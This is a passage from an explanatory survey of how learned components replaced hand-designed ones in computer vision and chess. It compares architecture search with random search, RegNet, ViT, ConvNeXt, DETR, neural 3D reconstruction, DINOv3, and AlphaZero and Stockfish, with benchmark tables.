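EfficientNet-B0 was about as accurate as ResNet-152 with less than a tenth of the weights, the strongest result for architecture search in the table. It is less clear how much of this came from the search, because a searched network also benefits from the blocks people chose, the scaling rule, and how they trained it.

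### Random search and the training recipe

The simplest check on the controller is to replace it with random choices. Zoph and colleagues did this in NASNet's search space. After short training runs on CIFAR-10, the best network found by reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best random one.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that other comparisons had used baselines that were too weak. The ENAS paper had compared its search method, which needs much less computation than earlier ones, with a single random network. DARTS, which also needs little computation, mixes all the possible operations in adjustable proportions so that gradient descent can choose between them. Its comparison on CIFAR-10 used 24 random networks.

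Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS. One version trained hundreds of random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and so on. Another shared one set of weights among all candidates, so it could compare 2,000 of them without training each from scratch. The table shows average test errors on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Test error, % |
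|---|---|
| Random search, as in the DARTS comparison | 3.29 |
| Random search that stops weak candidates early | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 |

DARTS lost most of its apparent advantage when Li and Talwalkar compared it with random search. On a language benchmark where lower scores mean better next-word prediction, random search with shared weights scored 55.5 and DARTS scored 55.9. A second run of random search with different starting values scored 56.5, a larger gap than the one between the first run and DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that the published material was not enough to reproduce any of them exactly.

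Random search does well partly because a network's accuracy often depends on only a few of its settings, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains. If only one of two settings matters, a nine-trial grid with three values of each tests just three values of that setting, while nine random trials test nine.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they compared eight networks that the method found with eight drawn at random from the same search space, and trained both groups identically. The random networks were better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while the choice of training recipe changed the accuracy of random networks by more than 3 points. The better recipes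 trained for longer, varied the training images more, and randomly disabled parts of the network during training.

The search space also left little room for search to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space, and all of them reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately worse set, average accuracy changed by only 0.18 percentage points. Most of the accuracy came from the hand-designed layout around the operations.

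In some search spaces, a better search method has little to gain over random search. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search over 2,000 networks reached an average accuracy of 93.66% on NASBench-101, a public collection of candidate networks with their measured accuracies. The best network scored 94.18%, so a better method could gain only about half a percentage point. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies good candidates, each won on three of six tasks, probably because the search space already contained many strong networks.

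Random search can only succeed like this if the people who define the search space have already excluded most of the bad networks. The space is therefore as much a product of hand design as the individual networks used to be.

### RegNet: designing the search space with data

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, made this hand design more systematic. They started with convolutional networks that have four stages and four settings per stage, such as the number of blocks and their width. These settings allow about 10¹⁸ networks. They drew 500 at random, trained each one briefly on ImageNet, and plotted what share of the networks had an error below each level. Then they restricted the settings, drew another 500, and compared the two plots. This is a better test of a restriction than comparing the best network from each group, which may have done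 well by chance.

Using the same value for two of the settings in all four stages did no harm. Requiring later stages to be at least as wide as earlier ones helped considerably, as did requiring at least as many blocks. The researchers then plotted the 20 best networks and saw that width grew roughly in a straight line from one block to the next. They turned this into a formula with a starting width and a slope, which left six settings and about 300 million networks. Trying about 32 random networks from this family, called RegNet, was usually enough to find a good one.

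A search like Zoph and Le's produces one network, whereas this procedure produces rules that people can reuse. For example, the best networks had about 20 blocks whatever the computing budget, which contradicted the usual practice of making larger networks deeper.

Radosavovic and colleagues also retrained the EfficientNets with their own plain recipe of 100 passes through the data and almost none of the usual measures against overfitting. The table compares the top-1 errors of EfficientNets and RegNets that need roughly the same amount of arithmetic.

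| EfficientNet version | Error as first reported, % | Error with the plain recipe, % | Error of comparable RegNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 23.7 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| B3 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| B5 | 16.7 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

The training recipe accounts for 4.8 points of B5's original result, more than the differences between the two families. The searched network stayed ahead at the smallest size, where Tan and Le had run their search. At larger sizes, the comparison probably favours RegNet somewhat, because its designers used plain training throughout, while a large network such as B5 may depend more on longer training and protection against overfitting. RegNet's speed advantage is easier to accept. One of its networks ran five times faster than B5 on a GPU, with a lower error under the plain recipe.

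### The Vision Transformer and the amount of data

All these searches kept the convolution and its built-in assumptions about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of these assumptions. They used the transformer, an architecture Google researchers had designed in 2017 for translating text, and changed it as little as possible.

A transformer processes a list of items, such as words. The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by learned weights to get a new list of numbers, called a vector. The network then adds a learned vector for the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these place vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

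The patches then exchange information through attention. For each patch, the network calculates how relevant every patch in the image is to it, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patches' vectors. For a patch showing a dog's ear, the network might assign a weight of 0.6 to a patch with the other ear and divide the remaining 0.4 among the others. Even in the first layer, a patch can use information from the opposite corner of the image, which a small convolution filter cannot reach. The designers still cut the image into square patches and applied some layers to each patch identically, but the network had to learn nearly everything else about the layout of images.

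Whether this was an improvement depended on the number of training images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong measures against overfitting, ViTs scored a few points below residual networks of similar size, and the larger ViTs did worse than the smaller ones. With 14 million images, they were about level. The larger ViTs showed their full advantage only with 303 million images, from a private Google collection called JFT. The next table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and the computing time for the first stage of training, in days on one core of a Google TPU chip.

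| Network | First trained on | Accuracy, % | Core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 14 million images | 85.30 | 230 |
| ViT-Large | 303 million images | 87.76 | 680 |
| ViT-Huge | 303 million images | 88.55 | 2,500 |
| BiT-L, a large residual network | 303 million images | 87.54 | 9,900 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet and 303 million images without labels | 88.4 | 12,300 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The convolutional network's built-in assumption improves accuracy by several points with a million training images, but gives no advantage with 300 million, because a network without it can then learn most of what it needs. The figures for training compute deserve more caution, because the researchers noted that training schedules and other settings also affect them.

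Attention compares every patch with every other, so the computation grows quickly with image size. An image with 196 patches needs 38,416 comparisons, while one of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches and needs almost 17 million. This is a serious problem for tasks such as object detection, which work on large images. The Swin Transformer addressed it by limiting attention to small windows and reducing the resolution in stages, which restored some of the assumptions that ViT had removed.

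### ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* how much of the transformers' lead came from attention. They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network from 2015, and made it more like the Swin Transformer one step at a time, without adding attention. They kept the amount of arithmetic roughly constant and trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Top-1 accuracy, % |
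|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1 |
| Training recipe used for vision transformers | 78.8 |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4 |
| First layer that cuts the image into 4 by 4 patches | 79.5 |
| Filters that each work on a single map, and more maps | 80.5 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, with 7 by 7 filters | 80.6 |
| Fewer non-linear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation steps | 81.4 |

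The last two networks in the table matched the Swin Transformer of the same size. About half of the total gain came from the training recipe, which made 300 passes through the data instead of 90 and varied the images more. Earlier comparisons between transformers and older convolutional networks had therefore partly reflected better training. Most of the other steps copied decisions people had made for transformers, and Liu and colleagues chose and ordered the steps by hand.

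The largest network in the resulting ConvNeXt family reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on ImageNet's full set of about 14 million images. The ViT pretrained on a similar amount of data had scored 85.3%. The training recipes differed, so the gap can't be attributed to convolution alone, but it is consistent with the idea that built-in assumptions help most when data is limited. With 300 million training images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found only a small difference in accuracy between a ViT and a residual network.

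### Whether search produced the best networks

Hu, Lu and Clune argued in 2024 that programs would come to design AI agents, and they gave architecture search as a precedent, writing that "the current best-performing CNN [convolutional network] models come from Neural Architecture Search". They cited two works. The first, a survey of architecture search originally posted in 2018, is too old to show which networks were best in 2024. The second presents DeepMAD, a 2023 method that sets a network's depth and widths by maximising a formula that people derived, without training any candidate networks.

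The best evidence for automatic search is EfficientNet-L2, whose design came from a searched network and which led the ImageNet ranking before ViT. Its 88.4% accuracy is also higher than ConvNeXt's 87.8%. But it trained on 300 million additional images, and people wrote the rule for enlarging it. BiT-L, a hand-designed residual network that also used those images, was less than a point behind. Architecture search clearly produced some of the best convolutional networks, especially small ones for phones, but the results don't show that it was better than hand design in general. They give even less support for the idea that it replaced hand design, since people designed the transformer, ViT and ConvNeXt.

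Prominent vision models of 2025 still used these architectures. Meta's DINOv3 is a Vision Transformer with almost 7 billion weights, and Meta also trained smaller ConvNeXt networks to reproduce its features. Google's SigLIP 2, which matches images with text, comes in several sizes of Vision Transformer. Google researchers had chosen the depth and width of one of them by training many smaller models and extrapolating from the results, which is much closer to RegNet's procedure than to Zoph and Le's.

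## Object detection and 3D reconstruction: removing the remaining hand-built steps

R-CNN, a 2014 object detector, took its features from a trained network, but a hand-written program still proposed candidate regions and a hand-written rule deleted overlapping boxes. Programs that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs kept even more hand-written steps. Researchers have since trained networks to take over these steps, and in detection they have largely succeeded. In 3D reconstruction, the networks are far faster than the old programs, but as of 2026 the most accurate results still often depend on at least one of the old steps.

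### Region proposals, anchors and duplicate boxes

R-CNN was slow because it ran its network separately on every proposed region. Its successor, Fast R-CNN, ran the convolutional layers once per image and cut the regions out of the resulting feature maps. But it still got the regions from selective search, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) replaced selective search with a region proposal network, a small network that slides over the same feature maps and learns to predict which places contain an object.

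At each position, this network starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, which people defined by combining three sizes with three proportions. For each anchor it outputs two scores, one for "object" and one for "no object", and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. A feature map with 2,400 positions therefore has 21,600 anchors. Designers also wrote the rules that match anchors to objects during training. These rules usually match several anchors to the same object, so the trained detector reports it several times.

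Non-maximum suppression deletes duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold is often 0.5, as in *Detecting Parking Spaces in a Parcel using Satellite Images* (2019).

Suppose two boxes on the same person are each 10 units wide and 20 high, and one lies 2 units to the right of the other. They share 8 × 20 = 160 units of area and cover 240, so the overlap is 0.67 and the rule correctly deletes one. If two people stand close together and their boxes, of the same size, are offset by 3 units, the overlap is 140 / 260 = 0.54 and the rule deletes a real person. A threshold of 0.6 would keep both people, but it would also let more duplicates through.

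### DETR: one prediction for each object

In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced DETR, a detector designed to output the final list of objects directly, without anchors or a suppression rule. A convolutional network turns the image into a feature map, and a transformer's encoder combines information across all positions in the map. Its decoder then turns each of 100 learned vectors, called object queries, into one prediction, either a box with a category or "no object". They tested DETR on COCO, a benchmark with 80 categories of objects. Its images contain seven objects on average and the fullest training image has 63, so 100 predictions are enough.

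During training, the program has to decide which prediction is responsible for which object. It calculates a cost for every pair:

cost = box error − probability of the correct category

The box error combines the distance between the two boxes' coordinates with a measure of their overlap. The program then chooses the assignment with the lowest total cost in which every object gets exactly one prediction. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the network makes three predictions:

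| Prediction | Probability of dog / cat / no object | Box error for dog / cat | Cost for dog | Cost for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.1 / 1.2 | −0.80 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.2 / 1.1 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.30 | 1.3 / 0.3 | 1.20 | −0.30 |

There are six possible assignments. Giving the dog to A and the cat to C has the lowest total, −1.10. Giving the dog to B instead would cost −0.90. (With 100 predictions there are too many assignments to try one by one, so the program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest one efficiently.)

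Prediction B is now left over, so its target is "no object", even though its box fits the dog almost as well as A's. B's probability for "no object" was 0.10, so its error is −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.3. DETR divides this error by ten, because most of the 100 predictions are empty and would otherwise dominate training. Training on this error teaches DETR not to produce duplicates, whereas older detectors learned to produce them and deleted them afterwards.

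This only works if the predictions can influence one another, which they do through attention in the decoder. Carion and colleagues tested this by applying non-maximum suppression to the output of each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, before the predictions could influence one another. After the last layers it slightly lowered the score, because it deleted correct boxes.

"End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers" compares DETR with Faster R-CNN, which other researchers had improved for five years. Longer training and more varied images strengthened Faster R-CNN further for this comparison. The table shows mean average precision on COCO. COCO averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so its scores are lower than PASCAL's.

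| Detector | All objects | Small objects | Large objects | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, usual training | 40.2 | 24.2 | 52.0 | 26 |
| Faster R-CNN, strengthened | 42.0 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 26 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 20.5 | 61.1 | 28 |

DETR matched the overall score with about the same number of weights, but it needed 500 passes through the training data, compared with 109 for the strengthened Faster R-CNN. It also scored 6 points lower on small objects. Its feature map was 1/32 as wide as the image, so an object 30 pixels across took up about one position. Doubling the map's resolution would have made attention in the encoder take 16 times as much computation.

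People still chose the number of queries and the terms and weights in the matching cost. They also tailored one step to the benchmark. Average precision rewards extra low-confidence guesses, so when a query predicted "no object", the program replaced this with the next most probable category, which raised the score by 2 points.

Later versions fixed most of the weaknesses. Deformable DETR, released a few months later, let each query attend to a few learned positions in feature maps of several resolutions. This cut training to 50 passes over the data and closed nearly all of the gap on small objects. According to *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026), RT-DETR was the first detection transformer of this kind to run in real time. It chooses its starting queries from promising positions in the image, which is part of what region proposals used to do,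 but it uses learned scores.

The suppression rule lasted longer in everyday use. Most versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, still relied on non-maximum suppression when *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presented one that did not. The new version scores between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, depending on its size, and takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image. Dropping the rule makes sense for speed, because the rule takes longer to run when a crowded scene produces more boxes.

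### The classical chain for 3D reconstruction

Structure from motion is the task of working out, from ordinary photographs, where each camera stood and where the visible points lie in space. COLMAP, released in 2016, is the most popular program for it. It works in four steps:

1. **Matching.** The program finds SIFT keypoints in every photograph and matches their descriptors between photographs.
2. **Geometric verification.** It picks a few matches at random, calculates how the two cameras must have stood relative to each other, and counts how many other matches agree. After many attempts it keeps the best answer and discards the matches that contradict it.
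3. **Triangulation.** It starts with two photographs and places each matched point where the two lines of sight meet. It then adds the other photographs one at a time.
4. **Bundle adjustment.** It moves all cameras and points together to reduce the reprojection error, the distance between where a point appears in a photograph and where the current reconstruction would put it.

Bundle adjustment minimises a sum over every point in every photograph:

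total error = Σ ‖observed position − projected position‖²

If the reconstruction puts the corner of a window at pixel (100, 200) and the photograph shows it at (103, 204), the error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. The program limits the influence of very large errors, because they usually come from wrong matches. COLMAP repeats the adjustment as it adds photographs. GLOMAP, a later program, saves time by estimating all the cameras at once.

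The projection formula in the last step comes from the geometry of cameras, so a network can't improve on it when there are enough correct matches. The chain is weak when there are too few. *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) lists the usual causes of failure: blank surfaces, photographs that barely overlap, cameras that rotated in place, and buildings with identical sides.

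Researchers first replaced single steps with learned versions, such as SuperPoint for finding keypoints and LightGlue for matching them. These help when the lighting differs a lot between photographs, but Pan and colleagues say SIFT is still the standard choice for matching in 2026.

### VGGT: cameras and depth in one pass

In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a single transformer to do the whole task. VGGT cuts each photograph into patches, uses an existing network, DINOv2, to turn the patches into vectors, and adds one vector per photograph for the camera. Its 24 pairs of layers alternate between attention within each photograph and across all of them. For each photograph, it outputs a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at every pixel, and nine numbers for the camera: four for rotation, three for position and two for field of view.

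The network has 1.2 billion weights and almost no built-in geometry. It learned from many datasets whose 3D structure was measured with sensors, generated by computer or reconstructed by structure-from-motion programs. Wang and colleagues also trained it to predict 3D points directly, but calculating the points from its predicted depth and cameras with the ordinary geometric formula gave a lower average error, 0.677 against 0.709.

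The camera-position test used ten random photographs per scene. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on how many pairs of cameras the program places correctly relative to each other, averaged over error tolerances of up to 30 degrees.

| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with learned keypoints and matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15 |
| VGGSfM, a trained version of the classical chain | 78.9 | 83.4 | 10 |
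| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.8 |

VGGT was about 75 times faster than the COLMAP chain and far more accurate. The test favored VGGT, though, because ten scattered photographs give COLMAP few matches to work with, and a tolerance of 30 degrees penalizes small errors only lightly. Adding bundle adjustment back still raised VGGT's RealEstate10K score by 8 points.

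VGGT's successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), mainly increased the scale, with 15 times as much labelled data and up to 10 billion weights. The error in 3D points fell steadily, from 0.275 to 0.073, as the number of training sequences grew from thousands to two million. On ETH3D, a dataset with laser-accurate measurements, the score at a strict tolerance of 3 degrees rose from 18.8 for VGGT to 56.3 for the largest new model.

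Part of the new training data came from the classical pipeline. The team started with 40 million videos, matched points with SIFT and several learned methods, and ran COLMAP to calculate the camera parameters. They rejected anything doubtful and kept 800,000 sequences. Training without such labels from the start did not work, and unlabelled video helped only after the network had learned from labelled data.

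### Where the classical steps still win

*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared these systems on all 25 scenes of ETH3D. The table shows the share of photographs for which each system found the camera's direction and position within the given error limits.

| System | Within 1° and 5 cm, % | Within 5° and 10 cm, % | Seconds per scene |
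|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5 | 84.6 | 2.0 |
| GLOMAP | 77.3 | 83.4 | 65 |
| COLMAP | 77.4 | 83.1 | 88 |

VGGT-Ω made up much of the difference in about a year and was slightly ahead at the looser limits, but the classical programs, using SIFT, were still clearly better at the strict limits. COLMAP with SuperPoint and LightGlue reached only 57.7% there, though it used half as many keypoints. Meza and colleagues chose well-lit scenes with plenty of overlap, which suit the classical chain.

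Small errors in camera position matter when a program uses the cameras to render a scene from a new viewpoint. Meza and colleagues measured the quality of such renderings in decibels, where a gain of 6 cuts the squared error to about a quarter. On the nine scenes of the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset, renderings averaged 21.7 decibels with VGGT-Ω's cameras, which took half a minute to calculate, and 27.6 with COLMAP's, which took 14 minutes. The researchers then refined VGGT-Ω's cameras by matching each photograph with its nearest neighbours and running bundle adjustment. This averaged 28.1 decibels in about 6 minutes and beat COLMAP's default settings on every scene.

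The combination is less reliable when the starting point is poor. On another dataset, Meza and colleagues refined the output of π³, an earlier one-pass model, and beat default COLMAP on 12 of 21 scenes, but on some of the others, such as a church interior, their result was several decibels worse.

Pan and colleagues used tourists' pictures of landmarks to test how the number of photographs affects each approach. They scored the results with a tolerance of 3 degrees.

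| Method | 5 photographs | 25 photographs | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT with GLOMAP | 39.6 | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| π³ | 46.2 | 36.6 | 35.2 |
| π³ followed by bundle adjustment | 54.0 | 57.8 | 45.8 |
| GLUEMAP | 54.3 | 63.5 | 73.0 |

With five photographs, the one-pass model π³ scored higher than the classical chain. As more were added, π³'s score fell while the classical chain's nearly doubled. Extra photographs give bundle adjustment more measurements to average over. In π³, every photograph attends to every other, and extra photographs seem to make it harder to pick out the relevant ones.

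GLUEMAP, Pan and colleagues' own system, uses each method where it is strong. It runs π³ on small groups of overlapping photographs, joins the groups with classical optimisation, and finishes with a bundle adjustment that uses SIFT points as well as points from the network. On ETH3D, that last step raised the score at a tolerance of 1 degree from 20.3 to 53.0. On three large scenes, some with thousands of photographs, GLUEMAP averaged 26.4 at 3 degrees, SIFT with GLOMAP averaged 2.6, and π³ ran out of memory.

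Memory is a practical reason to keep some classical steps. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) reports that VGGT can process at most about 60 images on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so its system processes a video in pieces and aligns them by optimisation. VGGT-Ω handles about 1,250 images on an 80-gigabyte card. But *Refin3R* (November 2026) still listed poor consistency between views and low local precision as common faults of one-pass models, especially on scenes unlike their training data.

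Johannes Schönberger, who wrote COLMAP, co-authored both VGGT-Ω and GLUEMAP, so the two papers don't simply represent rival camps. VGGT-Ω notes that bundle adjustment can reduce angular errors to a few hundredths of a degree in good conditions, and recommends one-pass output as a starting point for it. It also expects the accuracy gap to keep shrinking, which is reasonable given the improvement since VGGT.

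### DINOv3: one set of features for many tasks

Object detectors and 3D reconstruction systems increasingly start from features that were not trained for either task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a large Vision Transformer on images without labels. During training, a student network and a teacher network receive differently altered versions of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

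The researchers then froze the network and trained only a smaller part on top of it for each task:

| Task | Part trained on top | DINOv3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet images, % correct | Linear classifier | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20k) | Linear classifier | 55.9 | 63.0 |
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20k) | Decoder with 927 million weights | 63.0 | 63.0 |
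| Detecting objects (COCO) | DETR-style detector with 100 million weights | 66.1 | 66.0 |

The competing models for pixel labelling and detection were fine-tuned in full, with about 2 billion trained weights each. The detection model used DETA, a version of DETR that brought back non-maximum suppression, so that old rule reduced its accuracy little, if at all. For pixel labelling, the full decoder scored 7 points higher than the linear classifier, which shows how much a part designed for the task still adds. A Vision Transformer works on patches instead of single pixels, so its features give only a coarse outline of an object.

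The same features help in 3D. When Siméoni and colleagues replaced DINOv2 in VGGT with a DINOv3 model of the same type and retrained it, the RealEstate10K score rose from 85.3 to 86.3. The VGGT-Ω team found that their network needed four to eight times as many training steps to reach similar accuracy without starting from DINOv3. In medical imaging, *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes SegDINO, which combines frozen DINOv3 features with a light decoder and scores highest on several kinds of scan. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports a similar result for finding manipulated areas in photographs, though the researchers also adapted the network's weights.

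Training DINOv3 took a good deal of design. In long runs with large networks, the features of individual image patches had become worse even as the network got better at recognising whole images. To counter this, Siméoni and colleagues added a term to the training objective, called Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. They also mixed a large, automatically selected collection of training images with a small amount of specialised data such as ImageNet.

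## Chess engines: a learned evaluation inside a hand-built search

In 3D reconstruction, people still run hand-written bundle adjustment after a trained network because it makes the camera estimates more accurate. Chess engines, which Sutton also used as evidence in "The Bitter Lesson", combine learned and hand-written parts too. Their record is unusually precise because developers can measure almost any change by having two versions of a program play thousands of games. Between 2020 and 2024, the volunteers who develop Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, replaced its hand-written scoring function with small neural networks, but they still write its search by hand.

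### Search and evaluation

A chess engine's search plays out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can't reach the end of the game along every line, so it stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it has reached.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the evaluation in Stockfish 8, which won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The evaluation's terms covered the pieces each side had left, the squares they stood on, how freely they could move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each term was a feature in the same sense as a HOG number. The program multiplied each term by a weight and added the products, as a linear classifier does. Developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

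Suppose White is a pawn behind but has two bishops against a bishop and a knight, more possible moves and a better-protected king. With weights made up for this example, the score is:

| Term | White's advantage | Weight, in pawns | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pair of bishops | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Possible moves | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Pawns in front of the king | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
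| Total | | | 0.20 |

The engine would slightly prefer White. The sum includes 0.50 for the bishops even when blocked pawns leave them no useful moves, unless someone writes another term for that case. Engines therefore accumulated many terms.

The search assumes that each side picks the move best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of the search. If move A guarantees a score of 0.3, and the first reply to move B leaves a score of −1.0, the program can drop B without looking at the other replies, because that reply already makes B worse than A. Stockfish's developers added many riskier shortcuts based on chess knowledge, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply. The program also plays out any pending captures before scoring a position, since a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens would be misleading.

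Researchers had been trying learned evaluations since the 1990s. NeuroChess, a 1995 program, fed 175 hand-made features into a neural network and won 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. Later attempts played at master or grandmaster level, but Silver and colleagues noted that none could compete with faster hand-written functions in an alpha-beta search. A slow evaluation has to be much more accurate to make up for the positions the program no longer has time to examine.

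### AlphaZero: learning from its own games

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a database of human games and some hand-made inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself.

AlphaZero (2017) applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. For chess, its convolutional network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. The grids show where each kind of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, and facts the rules depend on, such as whether a player may still castle. The network outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win.

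AlphaZero uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and favors moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or have rarely been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores that position, and the program includes the score in the average for every move on the path. During training, the program ran 800 simulations before each move and chose moves in proportion to how often the simulations had tried them.

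Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 160, 560 and 80 times. The visits correspond to shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the search has found that the second move is better than the network suggested. Training then pushes the network's probabilities p towards the search's shares π, and its value v towards the game's result z:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

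If the network predicted 0.2 and the player then lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The improved network guides the searches in the next games, and those searches are used to correct it again.

AlphaZero started with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours. The training still used a lot of computation, because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips were generating the games.

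Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search suited a large network because it averages many scores, which tends to cancel the network's errors. Alpha-beta carries a single position's score up to the top of the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. People still supplied the rules of chess, the shape of the network and the search algorithm, but none of these contained advice about how to play well.

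### The match with Stockfish and the rematch

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. *AlphaZero Chess*, a report by Doggers for Chess.com, quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who found the result by itself "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish normally decides when to spend extra time on a critical move, but in the match it had exactly one minute per move. The version was a year old and had too little memory to store positions it had already searched. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that the two programs ran on very different hardware.

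In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match that dealt with most of these complaints. Stockfish had 32 GB of memory in this match, according to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018). It had 1 GB in the first match, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, although ChessBase puts that figure at only 32 MB.

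| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, counting a draw as half | 64% | 57.5% |

Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, where a lead of d points predicts a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). AlphaZero's 64% in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and its 57.5% in the second to about 52. The share of draws also rose from 72% to 84%, so Romstad was right that the first match had exaggerated the difference. But AlphaZero was still clearly stronger, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking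 time, and according to chess24, Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

The objection about hardware can't be fully settled, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would be very slow on ordinary processors. The match therefore compared each program together with the hardware it ran on.

Stockfish kept improving with a hand-written evaluation after it lost to AlphaZero. In October 2019 it won back the TCEC title from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. The Stockfish team estimated that version 11, released in 2020 and still without a neural network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

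### A small network that suits a fast search

The solution for alpha-beta engines came from shogi. In 2018 Yu Nasu described an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, that runs fast on an ordinary processor. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, brought it to Stockfish in 2019.

The blog post cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains the first version. Each input is a yes-or-no fact such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 41,024 of these for each king, but at most 30 are true at any time. The first layer has a column of 256 weights for each input, and its output is the sum of the columns for the true ones, plus a constant. If the knight moves from f3 to g5, the program only needs to change two columns:

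new sum = old sum − column for the knight on f3 + column for the knight on g5

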